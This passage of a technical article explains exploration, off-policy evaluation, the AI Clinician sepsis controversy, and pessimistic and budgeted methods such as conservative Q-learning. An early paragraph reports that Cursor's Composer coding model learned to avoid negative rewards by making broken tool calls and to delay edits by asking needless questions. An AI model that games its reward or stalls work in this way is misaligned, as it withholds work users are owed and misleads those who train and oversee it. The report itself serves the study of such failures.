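The large number of requests partly makes up for this. In a situation that accounts for 1 per cent of 400 million daily requests, a suggestion with a probability of 0.001 still appears about 4,000 times a day. Rare situations provide much less evidence, though the model may still learn something about them from similar ones, because it uses the same parameters for all situations.

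The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1 per cent, so the main improvement was fewer unwanted suggestions. These figures don't measure how many of the withheld suggestions users would have accepted.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar approach for Composer, Cursor's coding model. Cursor releases versions of the model to users and turns their responses into rewards. According to a summary of the post on the developer site daily.dev, Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Training on live use can therefore reward a model for avoiding actions that users would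 judge, which also leaves less evidence about those actions.

### Rates, costs and exclusions

None of these systems follows the classical decaying schedule.

| System | Does exploration decay or have a floor? | Who bears the cost? | What is excluded from the random draw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe's filter in 2018 | The probability depends on the fraud score, not on time | Shops or Stripe, through fraud losses | Almost all payments with the highest scores |
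| Eva | At least 500 tests per fortnight for types with enough arrivals | Tested travellers and people in Greece | Travellers from black-listed countries |
| IRS research audits | About 15,000 a year, with recent cuts | Audited taxpayers, many of whom filed correctly | People who file no tax return |
| Oralytics | Fixed upper and lower limits | Trial participants | The times at which prompts arrive |
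| Cursor Tab | No floor described | Programmers who see unwanted suggestions | Whether a suggestion enters the code, which the user decides |

Exploration floors suit these systems. Infection rates changed within days, so old test results soon lost their value. The IRS needs a new estimate of the tax gap from time to time, even if its audit model stops improving. Oralytics makes 140 decisions per person, which is too few for a guarantee about the distant future to matter. Stripe's rule doesn't decay with time, but exploration could still fall if a new model scored more of the blocked payments near 100.

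These systems also burden different people. Oralytics participants joined a registered trial with a consent procedure. Taxpayers can't opt out of a random audit, and a traveller whom Eva selected had to isolate while waiting for the result. When a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment, the shop normally loses the money. A budget for fraud that is let through on purpose limits the total loss, but someone still has to decide whether Stripe compensates the shops that received those payments.

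Most of these systems choose between two ordinary actions. Most arriving travellers went untested anyway, and a missed toothbrushing prompt does little harm. The clearest exception is Stripe, which deliberately allows some payments that its filter predicts will be fraudulent. Even there, the loss is financial, and the company can estimate and limit it in advance.

Exclusions make exploration safer but leave gaps in the data. Foreign travellers from blacklisted countries couldn't enter Greece, and border staff tested every Greek citizen who arrived from those countries. Eva's records therefore contain no results for the foreign travellers who would have come if Greece had let them in.

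Oralytics scheduled its prompts an hour before the brushing times that participants had given at the start. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) shows that these fixed times could stop matching when people actually brushed. If someone had named 8 a.m. but later began brushing at 10, that person's records can help show whether a prompt at 7 was useful, but they contain no prompts at 9, however often the algorithm randomised.

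## Estimating a different policy from logged decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform. If the data include random choices, the other policy can be one that nobody had in mind when the system made them. Bastani and colleagues estimated how many infections purely random testing would have found at the Greek border, although they never tested travellers that way. They could do this because they knew how likely Eva had been to test each type of traveller. Off-policy evaluation takes no new actions, so it puts nobody at risk, and a company can use the same log to examine many policies. How much the company can learn from the log depends on how much the logged decisions varied.

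### Four estimates from five orders

Suppose that 40 per cent of orders from new shops are low-risk, with a fraud rate of 1 per cent, and the rest are high-risk, with a rate of 5 per cent. The filter allows low-risk orders with probability 0.8 and high-risk orders with probability 0.2. The company wants to know what it would earn by allowing them all. The true answer is a loss of 50 cents per order (0.4 × $1.97 − 0.6 × $2.15), but the company has only this log, and a model fitted to earlier orders:

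| Order | Risk | Propensity of allowing | What happened | Weight | Model's estimate for allowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | 0.8 | allowed, earned $3 | 1.25 | $2 |
| 2 | low | 0.8 | allowed, earned $3 | 1.25 | $2 |
| 3 | high | 0.2 | blocked | 0 | −$1 |
| 4 | high | 0.2 | allowed, earned $3 | 5 | −$1 |
| 5 | high | 0.2 | blocked | 0 | −$1 |

The *direct method* averages the model's estimates for the actions the new policy would take. Here it gives (2 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 1)/5, or a gain of $0.20 per order.

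*Importance weighting* extends inverse propensity weighting from a single action to a whole policy. If μ is the logged policy and π the new one, each outcome r gets the weight

w = π(a | x) / μ(a | x)

where a is the action taken in situation x. The new policy always allows, so an allowed order gets a weight of 1/0.8 or 1/0.2, and a blocked order gets zero. The estimate is (3.75 + 3.75 + 15)/5, or $4.50, which is impossible because no order earns more than $3.

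*Self-normalised* weighting divides by the sum of the weights, 7.5, instead of the number of orders, and gives $3.00. This estimate always falls within the range of the observed outcomes. It is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks toward zero as the log grows.

The *doubly robust* estimator is augmented inverse propensity weighting applied to a whole policy:

(1/n) × Σ [ m(x, π) + w × (r − m(x, a)) ]

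Here m(x, a) is the model's estimate for the action taken, and m(x, π) is its estimate for the action the new policy would choose. Order 4 contributes −1 + 5 × (3 + 1), or $19, and the average over all five orders is $4.70.

None of the four estimates is close to −$0.50. Order 4 carries two thirds of the total weight, and if it had been fraudulent, the three weighted estimates would have been −$98.50, −$65.67 and −$98.30. A low *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common warning sign, and for this log it is 2. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests this measure as a way to rank evaluations by risk before they are used.

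The methods differ more clearly over many logs. The direct method keeps giving about $0.20, because the model overrates high-risk orders and adding orders doesn't change it. The other three converge to −$0.50.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, work out what happens when both the model and the propensities are wrong. Let Δ be the model's error and let δ = 1 − p/p̂, where p is the true propensity and p̂ the one used in the calculation. The bias is the average of

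- Δ for the direct method
- δ × the true value for importance weighting
- Δ × δ for the doubly robust estimator.

If the model is $1 too high and δ is 0.1, the doubly robust estimate is off by 10 cents. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are right. Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public classification datasets, revealing the result for only one randomly chosen label per example. The direct method had a large bias, while the doubly robust estimator had none and varied less than importance weighting.

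The gain in precision can be tiny, though. In the payment example, most of the variance comes from randomness in the outcomes, so the doubly robust estimator lowers the variance by only about half a per cent. With either estimator, the company needs about 25,000 logged orders to get a standard error of 25 cents.

### Plans of twenty steps

An assistant's decision often leads to another. Importance weighting evaluates a policy over a sequence of steps by multiplying the weights from all the steps.

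Suppose the logged policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the new policy follows one fixed plan. The chance that a record matches the plan at every step is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. With 100,000 records, there is a 91 per cent chance that none matches, in which case the plain weighted estimate is zero regardless of the plan's true value. If one record matches, the plain weighted estimate is about ten times that record's reward, and the self-normalised estimate equals that record's reward.

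Policies closer to the logged one are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy takes one action with probability 0.6 at each step instead of 0.5, the average squared weight over 20 steps is 1.04²⁰, or 2.2, so the effective sample size is a little under half the number of records. At a probability of 0.9, the average squared weight is about 20,000, and 100,000 records have an effective sample size of about five.

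One way to limit this growth is to weight each reward only by the steps that came before it, which helps when rewards arrive early. Another is to cap the weights. *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) caps each step's weight at 1 in an algorithm that learns action values from data collected under other policies. The paper proves that the algorithm's estimates converge to the optimal values without the GLIE assumption, so the policy collecting the data doesn't have to become greedy. But the data still has to include the actions whose values the agent is learning.

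A third way is to compare how often the two policies reach each state, instead of comparing whole histories. Many different histories lead to the same state, so this uses far more of the records. Yin and Wang (2020) show in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, the estimate's mean squared error can grow with only the square of the number of steps, rather than exponentially. The method requires the recorded state to contain everything that affects what happens next.

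*Fitted Q evaluation*, which *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced, avoids weights altogether. It estimates the new policy's action values by repeated regression. In each round, the target for a logged step is

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, and Q is the estimate from the previous round. The next action comes from the new policy, even if the log shows a different one.

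Suppose in one record an assistant asks for a refund, the shop requests a receipt, and the assistant gives up. In another, the shop's first message requests a receipt, the assistant sends it, and the user gets $20. Neither record shows an assistant that asks for a refund and then sends the receipt. Fitted Q evaluation learns from the second record that sending a receipt is worth $20, then assigns that value to asking for a refund in the first (ignoring discounting). This is right only if sending the receipt would have the same result in both conversations.

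The method's error bound depends on how well the chosen type of model can represent the action values, and on how well the log covers the states and actions the new policy would reach. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound multiplies the model's representation error by at least 60. If the logged policy takes some actions with probability only 0.01, this multiplier can be ten times larger. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* notes that one generally can't estimate the representation error from the data.

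*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found that none was clearly best. Fitted Q evaluation came within 10 per cent of the best result in 24 per cent of conditions, compared with 30 per cent for a hybrid of fitted Q evaluation and weighting, and 5 per cent for the recommended pure weighting method. Every method was less accurate on long sequences, especially the methods that depend on weights.

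### What the log cannot show

All these methods need *overlap*, meaning that the logged policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take. Suppose the filter in the five-order example had blocked all high-risk orders. The log would look the same whether their fraud rate was 5 per cent or 1 per cent, so no one could calculate the rate from it.

The estimators still produce a number. With a very long log, they would give:

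| Method | Estimated value of allowing every order | Implicit assumption about high-risk orders |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | $0.79 | worth nothing |
| Self-normalised weighting | $1.97 | worth the same as low-risk orders |
| Doubly robust, model says −$1 | $0.19 | worth what the model predicts |
| Doubly robust, model says $2 | $1.99 | worth what the model predicts |

The true value is still −$0.50. Without overlap, the doubly robust estimator can't use logged outcomes to correct the model's errors on the missing orders, so its estimate for them is the model's prediction. If the company assumes nothing except that each high-risk order would earn between −$100 and $3, the log shows only that the new policy's value is between −$59.21 and $2.59.

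Off-policy evaluation therefore relies on randomness in the earlier decisions. A company that doesn't yet know which policies it will want to evaluate has to give every action a positive probability now. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that if the designer knows nothing about the future policy or the rewards, choosing uniformly at random minimises the worst-case error of importance weighting. Few companies could accept this, since it would mean showing people content regardless of their preferences. Uniform choice is no longer best once the designer has some information about rewards.

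### Variation that nobody planned

Some logs contain useful variation even though nobody explored on purpose.

**Some people are stricter than others.** Suppose doubtful orders go to whichever clerk is free. For every 100 orders, a strict clerk releases 40, one of them fraudulent, and a lenient clerk releases 60, three of them fraudulent. If the lenient clerk releases everything the strict one would, the extra 20 orders contain two frauds, a rate of 10 per cent. The comparison doesn't require knowing the clerks' reasons, because the orders were assigned by chance. But it gives no fraud rate for the 40 orders in every 100 that both clerks would block.

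If last year's filter blocked scores above 60 and this year's blocks scores above 50, last year's records show what happened to payments that scored between 50 and 60. Fraudsters may have changed their methods since then, so it is safer to run several policies at the same time. *FAST-Q* (Agrawal, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) describes a card-game company that did this. It had three policies for offering players challenges and rewards, and reassigned players among them every 14 to 45 days.

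Even so, the overlap was only partial. The three policies tended to deal with players in different situations, partly because the assignment process favoured certain policies for certain players. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a network to describe players in a way that doesn't reveal which policy they were under, so that it can estimate how a player would respond to another policy's offer. They report better results than earlier methods, including 10 per cent lower recommendation costs. The estimates could be wrong, however, if the differences the network removes also affect how players respond.

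**Thresholds separate similar cases.** A payment that scores 49 is much like one that scores 51, but the filter allows the first and blocks the second. If the company can observe an outcome for both, such as whether the customer returns, it can compare payments on either side of the threshold to estimate how blocking affects that outcome near a score of 50. The comparison doesn't estimate the effect for payments that score 95. It also doesn't show how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent, unless the company assumes that the fraud rate just below the threshold continues just above it.

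Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2021) prove in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that a greedy agent can learn well when the situations it meets are diverse enough. For example, a doctor might choose between two drugs whose benefits each depend linearly on the patient's features. The greedy choice differs from patient to patient, so the doctor keeps seeing results from both drugs. If the patients who receive each drug also vary enough in every feature, the estimates for both drugs keep improving, and regret grows only logarithmically.

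Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi's condition has to hold for any rule the greedy agent might adopt, so it excludes cases where one action can look worse in every situation. The payment filter got stuck this way when it estimated that all orders from new shops were unprofitable. They also propose an algorithm that starts greedy and switches to deliberate exploration if its data is not varied enough. The estimates for patients who never received a drug also depend on the benefit being linear.

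#### Random clicks in place of random actions

Even when a website always shows the same results in the same order, its users vary in what they click. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to weight each outcome by the probability that the user clicks the item under the new ranking policy, divided by that probability under the old one.

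In their example, the old policy always puts one item third, where users click it 20 per cent of the time. The new policy often moves it up, and users would click it 48 per cent of the time. The estimate therefore counts each purchase that followed a click on this item 2.4 times (48 ÷ 20).

The method is unbiased if users had some chance under the old policy of clicking every item they might click under the new one, and if what they do after a click doesn't depend on the other items shown. The first condition fails if users might click items that the old policy never showed, because those items have no clicks to reweight. The click probabilities must also be correct. A log of one fixed order doesn't show how often users would click the third item if it came first, so this has to be estimated with a model of click behaviour.

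*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) addresses new actions and fully deterministic logs by using data from other domains. For example, if a film service has never recommended a certain film in one country, its records from another country may help estimate how the recommendation would perform. The estimate then depends on an assumption about what the two countries have in common.

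#### Text that a language model samples

Language models usually generate text by drawing each *token* (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. An assistant built on such a model therefore varies its behaviour without any added exploration, and its operator can record the exact probability of every token. Importance weighting can use these probabilities, but the weights can vary widely because a reply contains many tokens. Suppose a new model differs from the old one as much per token as the policies with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 differed per step. The average squared weight is then 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, for a reply of 100 tokens, and about 300 million for a reply of 500 tokens.

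Most of those differences don't matter, because many wordings amount to the same action. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the similarity between sentences when learning from users' responses, so that a logged sentence also provides evidence about others like it. This reduces the variance but can introduce bias if similar sentences have different effects.

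For an assistant that uses tools, the operator could treat "send the email" and "ask the user first" as the two actions, however the model words them. To estimate their propensities, the operator could have the model generate its next step many times from the same logged conversation, without carrying out any of those steps. If the next step is to send the email in 30 of 1,000 samples, the propensity is about 0.03. If it never is, the log probably contains no such case, and the value of sending remains unknown. Many systems exclude unlikely tokens or always pick the most likely one, which makes some propensities exactly zero.

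### The AI Clinician

Sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail, is a hard test for these methods. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. Choosing doses at random to find out which work best would be dangerous, but hospitals have records of many thousands of past treatments.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used such records to learn a treatment policy. They divided 17,083 intensive care admissions into four-hour steps, sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, and grouped the doses of the two treatments into 25 combinations. Survival scored 100 points and death scored minus 100. The policy could choose only treatments that doctors had given reasonably often in the same state.

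They then estimated the policy's value with self-normalised weights on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The median estimates were 84.5 for the AI's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI recommended.

A value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of roughly 17 per cent, after allowing for discounting over about 14 steps. This is close to the 16.4 per cent recorded in those hospitals. A value of 84.5 corresponds to roughly 2 per cent. Such a large drop in mortality from adjusting two treatments would be extraordinary, which is a reason to examine the estimate closely.

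#### Few matching records

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's creators, had described the difficulties a few months earlier in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They learned their own sepsis policy from similar records and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended. Those 25 had stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

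In one of the weighted estimates, a policy of never treating anyone ranked above all the others. The only records that match this policy come from patients who needed neither fluids nor vasopressors, and these patients usually survive.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by assuming that the AI's policy would take its recommended action 99 per cent of the time and some other action 1 per cent. This keeps every patient in the calculation but hardly changes which patients influence the estimate. If the policy divides that 1 per cent evenly among the other 24 actions, a single treatment decision that differs from the AI's recommendation reduces a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal.

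Gottesman and colleagues also examined the argument that patients do best when their doses match the policy's. In their data, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched their learned policy, but the same pattern appeared for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so nearly any policy that recommends small doses will appear right.

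#### Hidden reasons

The second problem is *hidden confounding*, where something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose half the patients in the same recorded state look worse at the bedside. Without a drug, 40 per cent of those patients would die, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The drug lowers each patient's risk by 5 percentage points, and doctors give it only to the half who look worse. In the records, 35 per cent of treated patients died, compared with 10 per cent of untreated patients.

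Every patient has an estimated propensity of 0.5, so overlap appears perfect. But the weighted estimate of mortality is 10 per cent if nobody is treated, when the true figure is 25 per cent, and 35 per cent if everybody is treated, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct these errors. No statistical test can establish that the records contain every relevant factor, so Gottesman and colleagues recommend relying on doctors' knowledge to judge whether they do.

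#### The criticism and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the published system in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in most of the 500 models Komorowski and colleagues had built, giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the weighting leaves out the hardest cases, because when a policy departs from the doctors' decisions for very sick patients, those patients' deaths count for almost nothing in its score.

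They also objected to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor, so the summary shows a patient with normal pressure who received the drug. Their own version, which used one-hour steps, recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low pressure.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that the estimate for giving no drugs covers only the healthiest patients, so it isn't comparable with the other estimates. They argued that the AI's policy can't have benefited in the same way, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much smaller group of patients, and that one patient's case proves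 little.

The explanation of the no-drug result is convincing, but it also confirms that the method can give a bad policy a high score by selecting healthy patients. The same error is less likely for the AI's policy because its recommendations differ from no treatment, but that difference doesn't measure how much of the error remains.

The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the AI's recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time. This overlap is useful for a single step, but few records match over a whole stay. Even if doctors agreed with the AI half the time at each step, only about one patient in 16,000 would match for 14 steps. The reply adds that the team's model of patients predicted 22.47 per cent mortality under the doctors' policy, close to the actual 22.5 per cent. This is a good check on the model for treatments that doctors commonly gave,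 but it doesn't test the predictions for a different policy.

Both sides agreed that the system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept and called for prospective trials.

#### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still working on the questions raised in that exchange. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) re-examines the length of the time steps. The sepsis therapy review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* says that policies learned from past records need careful validation, attention to causal factors and prospective evaluation before hospitals use them.

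*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studies how critical care physicians respond to an AI's advice. It judges their choices by experts' ratings of the possible treatments, and estimates the value of the AI's recommendations from held-out patient records. Expert ratings don't depend on finding matching records, but experts can share the mistakes of current practice. Only a trial that assigns patients to treatment with or without the AI's advice would show directly whether the advice saves lives.

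## Pessimistic estimates and limits on exploration

An agent often has to choose between a familiar action and one it has few records of. *Pessimism* means ranking actions by a lower bound on their value instead of the best estimate, which steers the agent away from actions it knows little about, so it learns less about them. *Budgeted exploration* also uses lower bounds, but it lets the agent keep trying and learning about uncertain actions as long as its total loss stays within a set limit.

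### Ranking actions by their lower bounds

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent has tried an action n times, with n fixed in advance. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a lower bound on the action's value that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

lower bound = average reward − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

A pessimistic agent takes the action with the highest lower bound. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the deduction is √(1.498/n).

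Suppose the agent has a *baseline* action it knows is worth 0.6, and a new action that has averaged 0.8 over 7 tries. The deduction for uncertainty is 0.46, so the new action's lower bound is about 0.34 and the agent takes the baseline. An optimistic algorithm such as UCB would add a margin for uncertainty instead, so it would try the new action again.

At the same average, the new action needs 38 tries before the agent prefers it. If the agent tries it with probability 0.5/t at decision t, the expected number of tries reaches 38 only after about 6 × 10³² decisions.

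Even 38 tries are too few if the agent checks the bound after every try and switches as soon as it passes 0.6, because a bound for a fixed number of tries can fail at some point in a long run. The agent can instead divide the permitted 5 per cent error among all possible numbers of tries, allotting 0.05/(n(n + 1)) to each number n. The new action then needs 166 tries.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the rewards, so its bounds are very conservative for payments. When rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, blocking an order is worth 0.971, and allowing one is worth 0.99 at a fraud rate of 1 per cent. The filter would need data from about 4,100 orders before it allowed them. With the exact method for proportions, 102 legitimate orders in a row would be enough.

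### Pessimism that confirms itself

Pessimistic estimates are deliberately low for rarely tried actions. In the example, the agent keeps taking the baseline, so it never tries the new action an eighth time and the bound stays at 0.34. If the new action is really worth 0.8, the agent misses out on 200,000 units of reward over a million decisions. Unlike the greedy payment filter, which got stuck after an unlucky fraud, this agent gets stuck even though its seven tries went well.

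A defender of pessimism can reply that a safe choice requires valid lower bounds, not calibrated estimates. The agent can be sure of getting 0.6 by choosing the baseline, whether the new action is worth 0.5 or 0.9. More generally, if all the bounds hold, the chosen action is worth at least the highest lower bound. The agent's loss compared with any other action is then at most the difference between that action's true value and its lower bound. A pessimistic agent therefore does nearly as well as the best action that its data covers well.

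Pessimistic estimates are enough for an agent that only has to avoid doing worse than a known baseline, provided the lower bounds are correct. Suppose a clerk phoned buyers to decide which orders to release. Even a lower bound based on thousands of the released orders may be far above the value of releasing every order, because the clerk screened out the others. Bounds also go out of date, so if the baseline gets worse and the agent has to switch, it will choose among the alternatives using old records.

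Sometimes there is no safe baseline. A patient with sepsis, for example, may die under any treatment, including none. Ranking treatments by lower bounds favours those that doctors have used most, because these treatments have the most records, even if a rarer one is probably better.

The reply also fails when somebody needs the estimate itself. Suppose 1,000 kinds of order have each been tried seven times, with an overall average reward of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages sum to 800, with a standard error of at most 5, but the lower bounds sum to 337. A company that used the bounds to estimate what its blocked orders would have earned would underestimate the total by more than half, because deliberate deductions don't cancel out as random errors do.

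### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied pessimism to neural networks that learn from a fixed log. Ordinary Q-learning is risky there because its target uses the highest estimate among the actions in the next state, even if the log doesn't contain that action. If the network overrates the action, the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states, and an agent with only a log can't correct it by trying the action.

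Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

α × (average Q for the new policy's actions − average Q for the logged actions)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Consider a single decision where 90 per cent of the records are of the baseline action, averaging 0.6, and 10 per cent are of the new action, averaging 0.8. If μ is the logged policy and π the new one, minimising the penalty plus half the squared error gives

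Q(a) = average reward of a − α × (π(a)/μ(a) − 1)

If the policy always takes the new action and α = 0.05, the estimate for the new action falls to 0.35 and the estimate for the baseline rises to 0.65.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the new policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee doesn't cover each action separately, and here the method overrates the baseline. The guarantee also requires the log to contain the actions being evaluated. In a lookup table, the estimate for an action with no records could fall without limit.

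Unlike a confidence bound, the deduction also depends on an action's share of the log rather than the number of records. With α fixed, the deduction for the new action is 0.45 whether the log has 70 records or 70,000, while Hoeffding's would shrink from 0.46 to 0.015. Kumar and colleagues note that the α required for a lower bound falls as the data grows, so a user could reduce α. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practical versions either fix α, often between 1 and 10, or adjust it automatically during training.

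In 2020, conservative Q-learning often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods on benchmark tasks. It is now a standard baseline, for example in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), which covers tutoring systems. But Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as highly sensitive to α and prone to excessive pessimism. They also discuss how performance often drops when an agent trained on a log starts learning from its own actions.

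Their alternative keeps the penalty but learns from whole recorded sequences instead of single steps. This moves the estimates towards the value of a mixture of the logged policy and the new one, so a milder penalty is enough. They report better results than earlier methods and no initial drop. The estimates are still not calibrated for the new policy, because they partly reflect the value of the logged policy.

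### Copying the baseline where records are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) restricts the policy instead of making the estimates pessimistic. If the log has fewer than a set number of records of an action in a given situation, the new policy takes that action as often as the baseline policy did. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the actions with enough records.

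Suppose the baseline policy takes A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent, and the log has plenty of records of A and B but only four of C. With a threshold of ten records, which *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used in its experiments, the new policy keeps C at 10 per cent and gives the other 90 per cent to the better of A and B. The 2017 paper proves that such a policy is, with high probability, at most slightly worse than the baseline.

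This rule also preserves the baseline policy's exploration. The agent continues to take C a tenth of the time, so it will soon have enough records to judge C. But if the baseline policy never took C, the new policy won't either. A second version of the algorithm drops a rarely recorded action if it looks worse than the alternatives. That version did better in experiments, but it lacks the safety proof and could permanently stop taking C after four unlucky results.

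### Exploring within a budget

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any time. If the baseline is worth μ₀ per decision, the total expected reward after every decision t must be at least

(1 − α) μ₀ t

Here α is the share the company is willing to lose. The *budget* is the amount by which the agent's total exceeds this floor.

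With μ₀ = 0.6 and α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.54 per decision. Each baseline decision earns 0.6, which adds 0.06 to the budget. An untried action might earn nothing, so trying it could use up 0.54. Nine baseline decisions therefore add enough to the budget for one try.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, selects the action with the highest upper bound, which is an optimistic estimate. It uses lower bounds, which are pessimistic, only to decide whether to take that action. It takes the action when the budget would stay above zero even if the actions tried so far were as bad as the data allows, and otherwise it takes the baseline.

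This avoids the trap in the earlier example. If the new action keeps averaging 0.8 and the agent uses the bound that holds for all n, 76 baseline decisions are enough to allow all 166 tries, so the agent has enough evidence to prefer the new action after 242 decisions.

If the new action instead averages 0.2, its upper bound falls below 0.6 after 31 tries. The agent then stops trying it, leaving only a rough estimate of how much worse it is than the baseline.

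The constraint adds a modest amount of regret, of order K/(αμ₀) for K alternative actions, up to a logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid added regret of this order in the worst case. A simpler algorithm that saves up its whole budget before exploring multiplies regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 17 in this example. The main analysis assumes that the agent knows μ₀, but Wu and colleagues show that learning it along the way increases regret only slightly.

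The limit applies to the running total, so it allows long runs of bad decisions. After 9,000 baseline decisions, the agent could make 1,000 tries in a row that earn nothing. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) is stricter and requires each decision to earn at least 1 − α of the baseline's reward. In the example, the action's lower bound of 0.34 is below the required 0.54, so the agent couldn't try it again. Self-confirming pessimism then returns unless evidence from similar actions raises the bound. Neither limit suits irreversible errors, because reward earned earlier can't make up for them.

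#### Old caution as a lasting debt

How an agent charges past tries against its exploration budget can matter as much as the size of the budget. Cheng (2026) compares two methods in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*. A frozen account charges each try according to the bounds at the time and never revises the charge, while a refreshed account recalculates past charges as the agent learns more.

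Cheng simulated 256 runs of 200 decisions, each with 32 candidate actions and a 5 per cent limit on losses. Rewards depended linearly on five features. When the agent started with 20 records of the baseline alone, it fell back on the baseline in 91.8 per cent of decisions with the frozen account and 12.1 per cent with the refreshed one. Starting with 20 records of varied actions prevented much of the excessive caution, reducing the figures to 19.4 and 0.5 per cent.

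Both accounts kept within the limit in every run. An agent not held to the limit earned slightly more but broke the limit in 16.4 per cent of runs. When the log held only baseline records, that agent earned 2.7 per cent more than the baseline, and the refreshed account earned 1.9 per cent more. The guarantee assumes that rewards are linear and don't change over time, and that the agent knows a bound on the noise.

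### New items in a recommender system

A film or song newly added to a catalogue has no records. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, first tested how a lower bound affects such items. They simulated a film service from real ratings, with 800 films in the log and 200 new ones. Their method, Safe OPG, had to find a policy whose lower bound was above 95 per cent of the logged policy's average reward.

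The resulting policies were safe but hardly ever recommended new films, even when the logged policy was far worse than choosing at random. The lower bound comes from importance weighting, which assigns zero value to actions missing from the log. If a policy gives 5 per cent of its recommendations to new films and otherwise copies the logged policy, its estimated value falls to the 95 per cent threshold before any deduction for uncertainty.

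Their remedy, DEPSUE, adds a budget. The company deploys a policy, measures its actual reward, and carries any surplus over the threshold forward to the next policy, which can then take more risk. They tested this on a document-labeling task with 8,000 logged labels and 2,000 new ones. Each entry below covers 30 runs, and the reward is relative to the logged policy.

| Logged policy | Method | Runs below the threshold | Reward | Share of new labels |
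|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Conservative Q-learning penalty | 30 | 0.843 | 28.4% |
| Poor | 5% random new labels | 0 | 0.992 | 5.0% |
| Poor | DEPSUE, one policy | 0 | 1.094 | 9.1% |
| Poor | DEPSUE, five policies | 0 | 1.032 | 10.8% |
| Near-optimal | Conservative Q-learning penalty | 30 | 0.592 | 30.1% |
| Near-optimal | 5% random new labels | 0 | 0.978 | 5.0% |
| Near-optimal | DEPSUE, one policy | 0 | 1.038 | 1.1% |
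| Near-optimal | DEPSUE, five policies | 2 | 0.968 | 2.4% |

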